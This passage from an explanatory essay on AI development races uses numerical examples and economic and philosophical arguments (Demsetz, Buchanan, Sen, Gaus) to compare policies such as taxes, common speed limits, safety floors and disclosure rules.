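The cut-off in this example is 2 plus the prize divided by each firm's loss in a catastrophe, which gives three firms. If each firm's loss were ten times the prize, the cut-off would be 2.1. A government applying this idea would need to know how the firms value the prize and the loss, as well as how many firms there are.

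The percentages refer to the danger once AGI arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, so a limit still delays AGI even where it makes the eventual AGI riskier. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what governments and researchers do with the extra time.

In UChicago Harris's account of the paper (2026), Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and speed. A cautious public project could also lead private firms to be more careful. Two of the paper's authors work at Harris, the university's public policy school.

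However, the case for fewer competitors depends on the model. In Gan's model, adding labs also raises the total risk in every case calculated. But in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold, and adding players makes them less reckless. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless one determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. Polborn wrote or co-wrote both papers, so the opposite results come from different assumptions about the race rather than a disagreement between economists. A competition authority could not tell from theory alone whether a merger of two labs would make AI safer.

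### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Speed can also mean how soon a firm releases a finished system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release too early or wait too long. A firm that releases first wins customers, which encourages haste. But it also shows its rival whether the technology is safe, which encourages the rival to wait.

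Suppose two firms have systems so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 20 per cent chance that they are unsafe. A safe system earns 1 across the whole market in each of two periods. Releasing an unsafe system costs 5 in liability, and the firms then withdraw it. If they release together, they split the market and the liability equally.

If both firms release immediately, they expect 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 in the first period and 0.8 in the second, or 0.6 in total. If they instead spend the first period testing, and the test catches every unsafe system, they expect 0.8. But if each firm's own test catches only 85 per cent, there is a 28 per cent chance that at least one firm misses the danger and releases an unsafe system. Waiting then gives them only 0.52, so early release is better for the two firms together.

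Whether the firms release early or wait depends on the first mover's advantage. Suppose a firm that releases a safe system first keeps 80 per cent of the market when its rival arrives. If one firm releases at once, the other gets 0.3 by doing the same and only 0.16 by waiting, so both release early. If the first mover keeps only 55 per cent, the other gets 0.36 by waiting, more than the 0.3 from releasing at once. Neither firm gains by releasing early while the other waits, so both wait.

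| | Test catches every unsafe system | Test catches 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Combined profit if the first mover keeps 80% (both release early) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Combined profit if the first mover keeps 55% (both wait) | 0.80 | 0.52 |

A regulator could reduce the advantage of going first, for instance by making it easier for customers to switch. With the perfect test, this ends a harmful race and raises combined profit by a third, but with the weaker test and everything else the same, it discourages a useful experiment and lowers combined profit by 13 per cent.

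When the first-mover advantage is intermediate, fear of missing out can decide the outcome. If the first mover keeps 70 per cent and the test is perfect, each firm wants to wait if the other waits and release if the other releases. Reassuring each firm that the other will wait could then be enough to make both wait, without any change in the market.

Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe system rises, the usual error changes from releasing too early to waiting too long. At still higher risks, no firm releases early, which is the right outcome. A harmful race is more likely when firms' technologies are similar, because a firm whose system turns out to be safe can then expect to face a rival, and so gains more from a head start.

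"Too long" here means longer than is best for the firms' combined profits. Suppose a safe system also gives customers a benefit of 1 in each period. If an unsafe release does 10 units of harm, a liability of 5 then aligns the firms' joint interests with society's. If the harm is 12, society is better off waiting even with the weaker test, and free-riding between the firms does some good. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend setting liability correctly before dealing with competition. If the first mover's advantage is hard to change, they see a case for direct regulation based on risk, like the European Union's AI Act.

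The argument for early release also requires that firms can withdraw a system before it does lasting damage. If they can't, releasing it has no value as an experiment, and the danger of waiting too long largely disappears.

### More safety research, faster racing

In Gan's model, if every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. This step corrects the labs' underuse of computing power for safety but does not change the rewards for speed.

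The labs cancel about a quarter of the benefit of a larger safety share by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. This estimate uses Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Five times the safety share therefore speeds up learning by a factor of 0.5 + 0.5√5, or about 1.6. Judging by Gan's results for faster learning, the risk would fall to about 46 per cent if the labs kept the capability share at 50 per cent.

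The labs do something similar if safety research becomes more productive at the old share, perhaps because of better methods.

| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Risk if capability research stayed at 50% | Capability research the labs choose | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.7% | 95% | 89.1% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 50% | 75.0% |
| 1.25 | 63.0% | 61% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 | 51.1% | 78% | 59.1% |
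| 2 | 31.6% | 95% | 44.0% |

When safety research becomes more productive than in the baseline, the labs race faster, which offsets 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. Better safety research is therefore still well worth having. But the labs also race faster when safety research is less productive than in the baseline. Raising its productivity from 0.75 to 1 would slow them down and cut the risk by 14 points, compared with 11 if their speed stayed constant.

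The response can go in either direction because the productivity of safety research has two effects on the value of a month's delay. When research is more productive, each month of learning removes a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but less danger is left to remove. For a racing lab, these effects nearly balance at Gan's baseline. A government that was sure safety research is less productive than Gan assumes could expect the race to reinforce its efforts at first.

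The labs in the model can race harder because they give no weight to revenue from customers. A real lab needs that revenue to pay for chips, so it would probably speed up less, and a safety requirement would achieve more than Gan's figure.

### Telling rivals where they stand

A government might also require labs to disclose how capable their systems are. Labs would then know each other's capabilities, but they would still be racing, and economists disagree about whether disclosure makes the race safer.

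Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in a 2016 model that a partial step could increase the danger. Their model has much the same rules as Bova and colleagues' model of windfall clauses, in which each competitor gives up speed for safety and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of a disaster.

Take two teams whose capabilities could each be anything from 0 to 2, and suppose that each regards losing as no better than a disaster. Solving the game for different levels of knowledge gives these risks:

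| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% |
| Both | 42% |

A team that knows neither team's capability has little to gain by cutting safety, because the other team is probably well ahead or well behind. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, so weaker teams take more risk. When both capabilities are public, the winner's safety level depends on its lead, so teams that are almost level choose almost no safety.

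In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a draft that led to *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery, Park and Trager trace this result to the 2016 model's extreme assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. They allow for luck, so a small lead only makes victory more likely. They call a race more decisive when small leads matter more.

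Public information then has two effects. Teams that learn they are close in capability cut corners on safety, while teams that learn they are far apart compete less. In a very decisive race the first effect is larger, as in the 2016 model. In a less decisive race, cutting corners raises a team's chance of winning by less, so most teams invest more in safety once they know how their capability compares with their rivals'. Teams that know only their own capability keep taking risks, so public information is usually safer.

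In Gan's baseline, a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize. This makes the race much less decisive than one in which the slightest lead always wins, which favours disclosure. But the figure comes from Gan's fitted contest, and a government that expected the first superintelligence to bring permanent dominance would see the race as far more decisive.

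Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters, because losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and because each team relies on the other's safety work. A rule that covers only the leading lab would miss this part of the danger.

In both models, teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a rival for breaking an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, visibility helps mainly by making such punishment possible. Disclosure could therefore be essential to an agreement even if it is harmful without one.

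Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes its findings about how to make AI more capable. This ends the contest because no lab can get ahead. Each lab's research also speeds up everyone's progress, so the lab bears all the danger its own work adds. Capability research falls to 0.06 per cent of computing power, the same as under a common rule.

This result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. If they publish late or keep some of it private, they regain part of the head start and the reason to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings to go faster. Publishing would then be a partial step that slows one country's labs and helps another's.

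### Does falling behind make people reckless?

Most of these results depend on how competitors respond to each other, which researchers can test with human players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid 1.4 more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

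The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. But a winner, or a player who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. They found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after players had departed from the original model's predictions. People in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction,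 but the regressions and the discussion support this one.)

The finding about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose it again, so the data don't show that laggards in general are more reckless.

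The evidence that people copy their rivals is better. In one of the main regressions, a rival's Unsafe choice almost doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next, if the player had just chosen Safe and the race was roughly level. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

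The payoffs can explain much of this without any special fear of falling behind. If the race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, they tie and each gets 59. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. After allowing for the possible setback, the player's expected payoff is about 99 when the maximum risk is 90 per cent and about 103 when it is 60 per cent. As in the 2016 model, the slightest lead wins the whole prize, so a player does better by being a little less safe than the rival at either level of risk.

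Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 per cent is a partial step, similar to a heavier penalty for accidents. A player who creates danger stands to lose more, but the reward for speed stays the same. The change made no clear difference, which fits the argument that penalties do little while competition is strong. But the sample was too small to rule out a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the result could differ in a race where a small lead mattered less.

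Unlike AI developers, the players were also individuals playing for small stakes. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game had no externality. Each player could see the rival's choices and progress, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure helps.

### What nobody has tested

Apart from this experiment, the evidence for these results comes from mathematics and simulation. Choi and colleagues cite evidence that AI firms gain from going first, for instance by collecting data from users, but this supports an assumption of their model, not its conclusions. They also cite work suggesting that this advantage may be weaker where rivals can get similar data. Emery and colleagues use the Manhattan Project as an illustration, arguing that uncertainty about Germany's progress helps explain why the United States put speed before safety, but one historical case isn't enough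 to separate the effect of that uncertainty from other wartime pressures.

None of these studies measures how real AI companies responded to a safety floor, a limit on computing power or a disclosure rule. The proofs show that a partial step can backfire under the stated assumptions, but do not estimate how often it would.

Laufer and colleagues' prediction may be the easiest to check. If a weak floor on adapters backfires as they describe, creators should spend less on safety after the rule takes effect, and products that were above the floor should become less safe until they only just meet it. A regulator that recorded creators' safety spending and product safety before introducing the rule could detect these changes and extend the floor to creators.

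## Choosing a policy when the optimum cannot be reached

Governments must choose among imperfect policies even though partial steps can backfire. Suppose the two developers' governments can either sign a weak accord this year that holds both to a speed of 8, or keep negotiating for a common rule of 4. The accord gives a total of 0, compared with −9 for the race and 16 for the rule. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much weight to give the 16 while nobody can achieve it.

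### Demsetz's nirvana objection

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz complained that policy analysts often compare an existing institution with an ideal one and, if the two differ, conclude that the existing one is inefficient. He called this the nirvana approach and preferred to compare arrangements that could exist.

The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), which is sympathetic to Demsetz, describes him as attacking a 1962 argument by Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had written that free enterprise invests too little in invention, so the government or some other non-profit body should pay for research. Demsetz objected that Arrow had looked closely only at the market. *The Nirvana Approach* compares this to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other.

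Demsetz called this mistake the "grass is always greener" fallacy, and it is easy to make about AI. The two developers lose 25 by racing, but that alone doesn't justify having an international agency set their speed, because the agency might set it badly. The total is 8x − x² when both developers move at speed x, so any limit below 9 gives a higher total than racing. But a tax of 3 gives 12, and the agency does better than that only if it sets a limit between 2 and 6. If the industry can persuade the agency to set the limit at 7, the tax is the better policy.

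Another mistake is to ignore the cost of the remedy. Some iron ore stays in the ground because it costs more to dig up than it is worth, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. Demsetz made the same argument about uninsured risks. In the example, the common rule beats the tax by 4. If inspecting the developers costs over 4 more than collecting the tax, the tax is better, even though it leaves them further from the optimum.

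Demsetz also warned against assuming that people could be different from how they are. Insured people take less care, for example, and he counted this as a cost of insurance like any other. Developers mind losing the race, so in a game played once they go at a speed of 9 even if they have voluntarily pledged to go at 4. The pledge is then worth −9, whereas it would be worth 16 if they didn't mind losing.

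Analysts can still use an ideal to compare practical options. Demsetz allows them to measure how far each option falls short of it and pick the closest, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021). He objects to comparing a single real option with the ideal and stopping there. Opponents of regulation can make this mistake too, for instance by rejecting a treaty because somebody will cheat on it. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz himself of taking the nirvana approach in his 1967 paper on the origins of private property.

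Counting every cost also does not prove that the existing arrangement is the best available. In *Information and economic efficiency*, Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1994) show that a market in which insured people take too little care can be inefficient even by a standard that allows for limits on information, and they identify what a government can do that the market cannot. An AI race could likewise be wasteful even after we count the full cost of inspecting labs.

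### Who is the advice for?

James Buchanan, who worked out the case of the polluting monopolist, had another objection to optimal policies, which was that they are advice somebody has to want to follow. His Nobel lecture, *The Constitution of Economic Policy* (Buchanan 1986), credits this idea to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, quotes Buchanan's summary that economists should stop giving advice "as if they were employed by a benevolent despot" and look at how political decisions are made.

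Econlib's account of Buchanan's work on taxation describes a benevolent despot as a ruler who wants only to do good and faces no political constraints. A government would have to meet both conditions to carry out a computed optimum unchanged.

Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan develop the argument in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*. They argue that an economist who expects companies to pursue their own interests should expect the same of politicians, unless something explains why people change when they enter government.

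Suppose an official sets a common speed limit for the two developers, and each unit of that limit is worth 4 to the official in jobs, donations or national prestige. The official maximises 8x − x² + 4x and chooses 6, so the total, 8x − x², is 12. A study showing that the optimal speed is 4 would not change this choice, because the official isn't maximising the total alone. A law that barred any limit above 5 would raise the total to 15.

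Brennan and Buchanan use the example of a person hiring a builder to explain why rules should assume the worst. The customer may trust the builder, but the lawyer who drafts the contract still assumes that the builder will cheat if given the chance, because the contract is meant to cover that case. By the same reasoning, whoever drafts an AI agreement should assume that each signatory will hide its progress when it benefits from doing so. Brennan and Buchanan accept that strict rules also stop well-meaning officials from doing something useful. For example, the law against limits above 5 would forbid a limit of 7 even if 7 turned out to be the best speed.

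Anyone comparing rules needs some way to tell which results are better, and a measure of total welfare is one way. Brennan and Buchanan think it misleading to assume a benevolent despot even when an economist only wants to rate policies as good or bad, but that seems too strong.

Buchanan's test, as Vanberg describes it, is whether a change in the rules lets all the players play a better game. The common rule passes because both developers gain from it. Restraining only developer 1 raises the total by 12.5 but fails because developer 1 loses 12.5. Developer 2 gains 25, so it could pay developer 1 enough to leave both better off, but someone would have to enforce the payment.

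### Ranking two options without the best one

The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen goes further than either of them. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) argues that we can decide which of two imperfect societies is better without knowing what a perfectly just one looks like. Similarly, knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world doesn't help us compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley.

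Likewise, a government choosing between AI policies can see that the tax, which gives 12, is better than one-sided restraint, which gives 3.5, without knowing that 16 is the maximum.

Sen argues that knowing the ideal isn't enough to rank policies by their distance from it, because policies can fall short in different ways and knowing the ideal doesn't determine how to weigh them. Suppose one AI accord leaves a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe with several competing developers, and another leaves a 5 per cent chance but gives one company control of all advanced AI. We can't work out which accord is closer to the ideal just from knowing that the ideal has no danger and no monopoly.

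Economic models avoid this problem by building the weights into a welfare function. But that function can rank the two accords directly, so choosing between them doesn't require finding its maximum.

The Crooked Timber blog post *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that Sen still needs an ideal. Its example is a generation that must make sacrifices so that later ones can live in a more just society. Comparing this year's options with each other would overlook the purpose of the sacrifice.

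The philosopher John Simmons made a similar objection in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). For someone trying to reach the highest peak, the taller of two nearby hills is a better place to go only if it is on the way. A reform that improves things now can prevent a much better one later. Critics of a weak AI accord often make this argument. They fear that politicians will sign the accord, decide they have dealt with the problem and lose interest in a common rule.

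The two-developer example shows how large that effect has to be. If the governments sign the weak accord now, they get 0 a year. After two years they may still agree on the common rule, which would give them 16 a year for the remaining eight years of a ten-year period, or 128 in total. If they hold out, the race continues for two years and they lose a total of 18, after which they either agree on the rule or sign the accord. Holding out is better only if signing now would cut the chance of getting the rule by more than 18/128, or about 14 percentage points.

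An accord could also raise that chance, for example if its auditors learned how to measure what a common rule would limit. The White House Accord has external auditors but no limit on speed, so it might raise or lower the chance.

Simmons is right that a government should look beyond the next step. But the calculation uses the best agreement the governments could reach, which in this example happens to match the planner's optimum. If their best possible agreement were worth 12, the calculation should use 12. Sen could also accept the calculation, because it only compares two ten-year plans.

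### A nearby improvement or a distant ideal

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus pictures possible societies as a landscape in which better ones are higher up and similar ones are close together. He argues that knowing the ideal is useful only if the landscape is somewhere between smooth and completely jagged. If it has a single smooth peak, like Mount Fuji, people can reach the top by always walking uphill, so they don't need to know where it is. If it is completely jagged, people can't learn anything about one society from similar ones, so nobody can locate the ideal with any confidence.

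People know less about a society the more it differs from their own. Gaus concludes that they often have to choose between a fairly certain improvement close to their current society and an ideal that is better in theory but much less certain.

In the two-developer example, the total has a single peak when both developers face the same speed limit. Lowering the limit from 9 to 8, then to 7 and so on, raises the total each time until the speed reaches 4. A regulator could find the optimum by lowering the limit until the total stopped rising, provided that each mistake was reversible.

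In Laufer and colleagues' work on safety floors, a regulator that gradually raised the floor on the firm that adapts a model would see safety fall at first, and might give up just before it rose. This is the situation Simmons has in mind. But the regulator can get past this drop without knowing the best possible floor. It only needs to know that some higher floor, such as 1.2, is better than none.

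Gaus's warning about distant ideals also applies to models of AI risk. Jones's optimum can drop from decades of AI use to none when one guess about the danger doubles, so it would be risky to sacrifice much now to reach a particular optimum. In the ten-year example, if the common rule were worth 8 a year instead of 16, refusing to sign the accord would make sense only if signing cut the chance of getting the rule by more than 28 percentage points.

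But even small changes to today's rules have uncertain effects when the technology changes quickly, because the new rules might apply next year to much more capable systems.

### A planner with limited powers

A planner is still useful if it faces the same limits as a real government. The planner behind the first-best optimum chooses speeds directly. A constrained planner chooses a policy, and the developers then choose their own speeds. Its problem is to maximise

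W(x(p)), for p in F

where F is the set of feasible policies, x(p) is the pair of speeds that the developers choose under policy p, and W is total welfare. The result is a second-best optimum, because the planner can't remove the developers' rivalry, only change what they do about it.

Suppose the governments can charge for speed but will not accept a charge above 3, perhaps because they can document the danger but can't agree on the size of the prize. The total rises until the charge reaches 5, so the best feasible charge is 3, which gives a total of 12.

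The developers may also have to consent to this charge. Without a refund, it would leave each of them with −12, which is worse than the race. A fixed refund of at least 7.5 to each developer would make the charge acceptable, so a constrained planner could keep up to 10.5 of the 18 that each developer pays and spend it on inspections.

The best limit also depends on what inspectors can observe. Suppose every developer can hide 2 units of speed from them. A common treaty limit of 4 then leads to actual speeds of 6 and a total of 12. A planner that knows this would set the limit at 2, which leads to the first-best speed of 4 and a total of 16.

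Economists call limits like these incentive constraints, and Leonid Hurwicz pioneered the study of them. A developer won't reveal information that a regulator will use against it, and it will obey an order that nobody can check only if obeying is in its interest. The staged approval of Guerreiro and colleagues respects the first constraint, because regulators don't need to ask developers what they believe about the risk.

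### Listing and ranking the feasible policies

A government without a full model can do something similar with a short list:

1. List the policies it could actually adopt, including doing nothing. Leave out any that depend on powers nobody has or on consent nobody will give.
2. Predict the race equilibrium under each policy, meaning what the developers will do once they have adjusted to it.
3. Rank the outcomes with one measure of welfare, after subtracting the cost of running each policy.
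4. Repeat the ranking with other estimates of the danger and other assumptions about how rivals respond.

The table does this for the two developers. The "Basic total" column uses the original example. In the next column, each developer speeds up by half a unit for every unit the other slows down, as in the earlier leakage example. The last two columns change the harm each unit of speed does to each developer from 3 to 1 or 5, and the developers adjust their speeds accordingly.

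| Policy | Speeds in the basic example | Basic total | Total if rivals respond | Total if harm is 1 | Total if harm is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 9 and 9 | −9 | −9 | 55 | −49 |
| One-sided restraint (developer 1 at 4) | 4 and 9 | 3.5 | −12.1 | 51.5 | −32.5 |
| Tax of 3 on both | 6 and 6 | 12 | 7 | 64 | −16 |
| Common rule of 4 | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 48 | −16 |

The common rule ranks first on the basic totals, followed by the tax, one-sided restraint and no policy. Only part of that order holds in the other columns.

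One-sided restraint is worse than doing nothing if rivals respond or if AI is much safer than expected. The tax is less effective if rivals respond, because each developer adds back some of the speed that the other gives up, and both settle at 7 instead of 6. But the tax does better than both no policy and one-sided restraint in every column, so a government that can impose it can rule out those options without first resolving how dangerous AI is.

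Choosing between the tax and the common rule is harder because it depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is only 1, the best speed is 8. Developers who pay a tax of 3 choose exactly that speed, while a rule of 4 slows them so much that they would be better off racing. With the other payoffs unchanged, the rule is better than the tax only if the harm is between about 2.3 and 5.

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. If a government can't say how likely each column is, the tax and the common rule are both maximal and neither is optimal. Sen argues that it is reasonable to choose either option but unreasonable to refuse to choose. His example is Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. Here, failing to choose means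 that the two developers keep racing.

Rough probabilities are sometimes enough to choose between the tax and the common rule. If the harm is either 1 or 3 and rivals don't respond, the tax does better on average when the chance that the harm is 1 is above 20 per cent. A government that distrusts even rough probabilities could compare how far each policy might fall short of the best one. In the table, the tax is never more than 9 below the best policy in its column, while the common rule is 16 below when the harm is 1. This favours the tax, unless the governments could quickly revise the rule as they learned more.

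### What the first-best figure adds

The first-best total in the basic example is 16, so a government with the tax in place can gain at most 4 more. Spending 5 on negotiations to replace the tax would be a waste, however much better the replacement looked. A government with only one-sided restraint can gain up to 12.5 more, which would justify much more effort.

The first-best total can also show that the list of policies is too short. If harm is 5, the best speed is zero and the first-best total is 0. The tax and the common rule tie at −16, far below the first-best total. A minister who saw only the table might pick either one. The first-best total is a reason to look for a stricter policy first.

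But the first-best figure doesn't show which row to choose. Each row's total depends on what the developers do under that policy, and the order would be the same if nobody had worked out the planner's optimum. This is also true of the common rule, whose basic total equals the first-best one but assumes that the rule holds.

### When the common rule might fail

Suppose the common rule collapses with probability p and both developers go back to racing. Its expected total is

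16(1 − p) − 9p = 16 − 25p

This is below the tax's 12 when p is above 16 per cent, so a rule that would reach the planner's optimum five times out of six is a worse choice than the tax, which never reaches it.

The threshold depends on how the rule fails. If one developer keeps to 4 while the other goes back to 9, failure gives 3.5 instead of −9, and the tax is better only when p is above 32 per cent. Before rejecting a rule as unreliable, a government should therefore ask what would happen if someone broke it.

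It should also apply the same test to the tax, because comparing a rule that might fail with a tax assumed never to fail would repeat Demsetz's "grass is always greener" fallacy. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the tax collapses into a race, its expected total is 9.9, and the tax is better only if the rule fails more than about 24 per cent of the time.

A less ambitious rule may be better than either. A common limit of 5 gives a total of 15 if it holds, and developers have less to gain by breaking it. Suppose a limit of 4 fails 20 per cent of the time and a limit of 5 fails 5 per cent of the time. The expected total is then 11 with a limit of 4 and 13.8 with a limit of 5, so a constrained planner would choose 5 over both the tax and the first-best speed.

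Governments might also combine the rule with the tax, but the timing matters. If the tax starts only after somebody breaks the rule, it limits the harm when cooperation fails, but it also weakens the punishment for cheating. The developers would fall back to 6 each instead of −4.5, so a cheater would still gain 12.5 once but then lose only 2 a period. A developer would keep to the rule only if it gave the next period at least 0.86 of the weight it gives the current one, instead of 0.5.

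Charging the tax from the start and giving each developer a fixed refund is safer. A developer that breaks the rule then goes at 6 instead of 9 and gains only 2 from the first period of cheating. If the rule collapses anyway, the tax remains and the total falls to 12. The expected total is 16 − 4p, which is at least as good as the tax alone whatever the chance of failure, as long as the governments can collect the tax from both developers.
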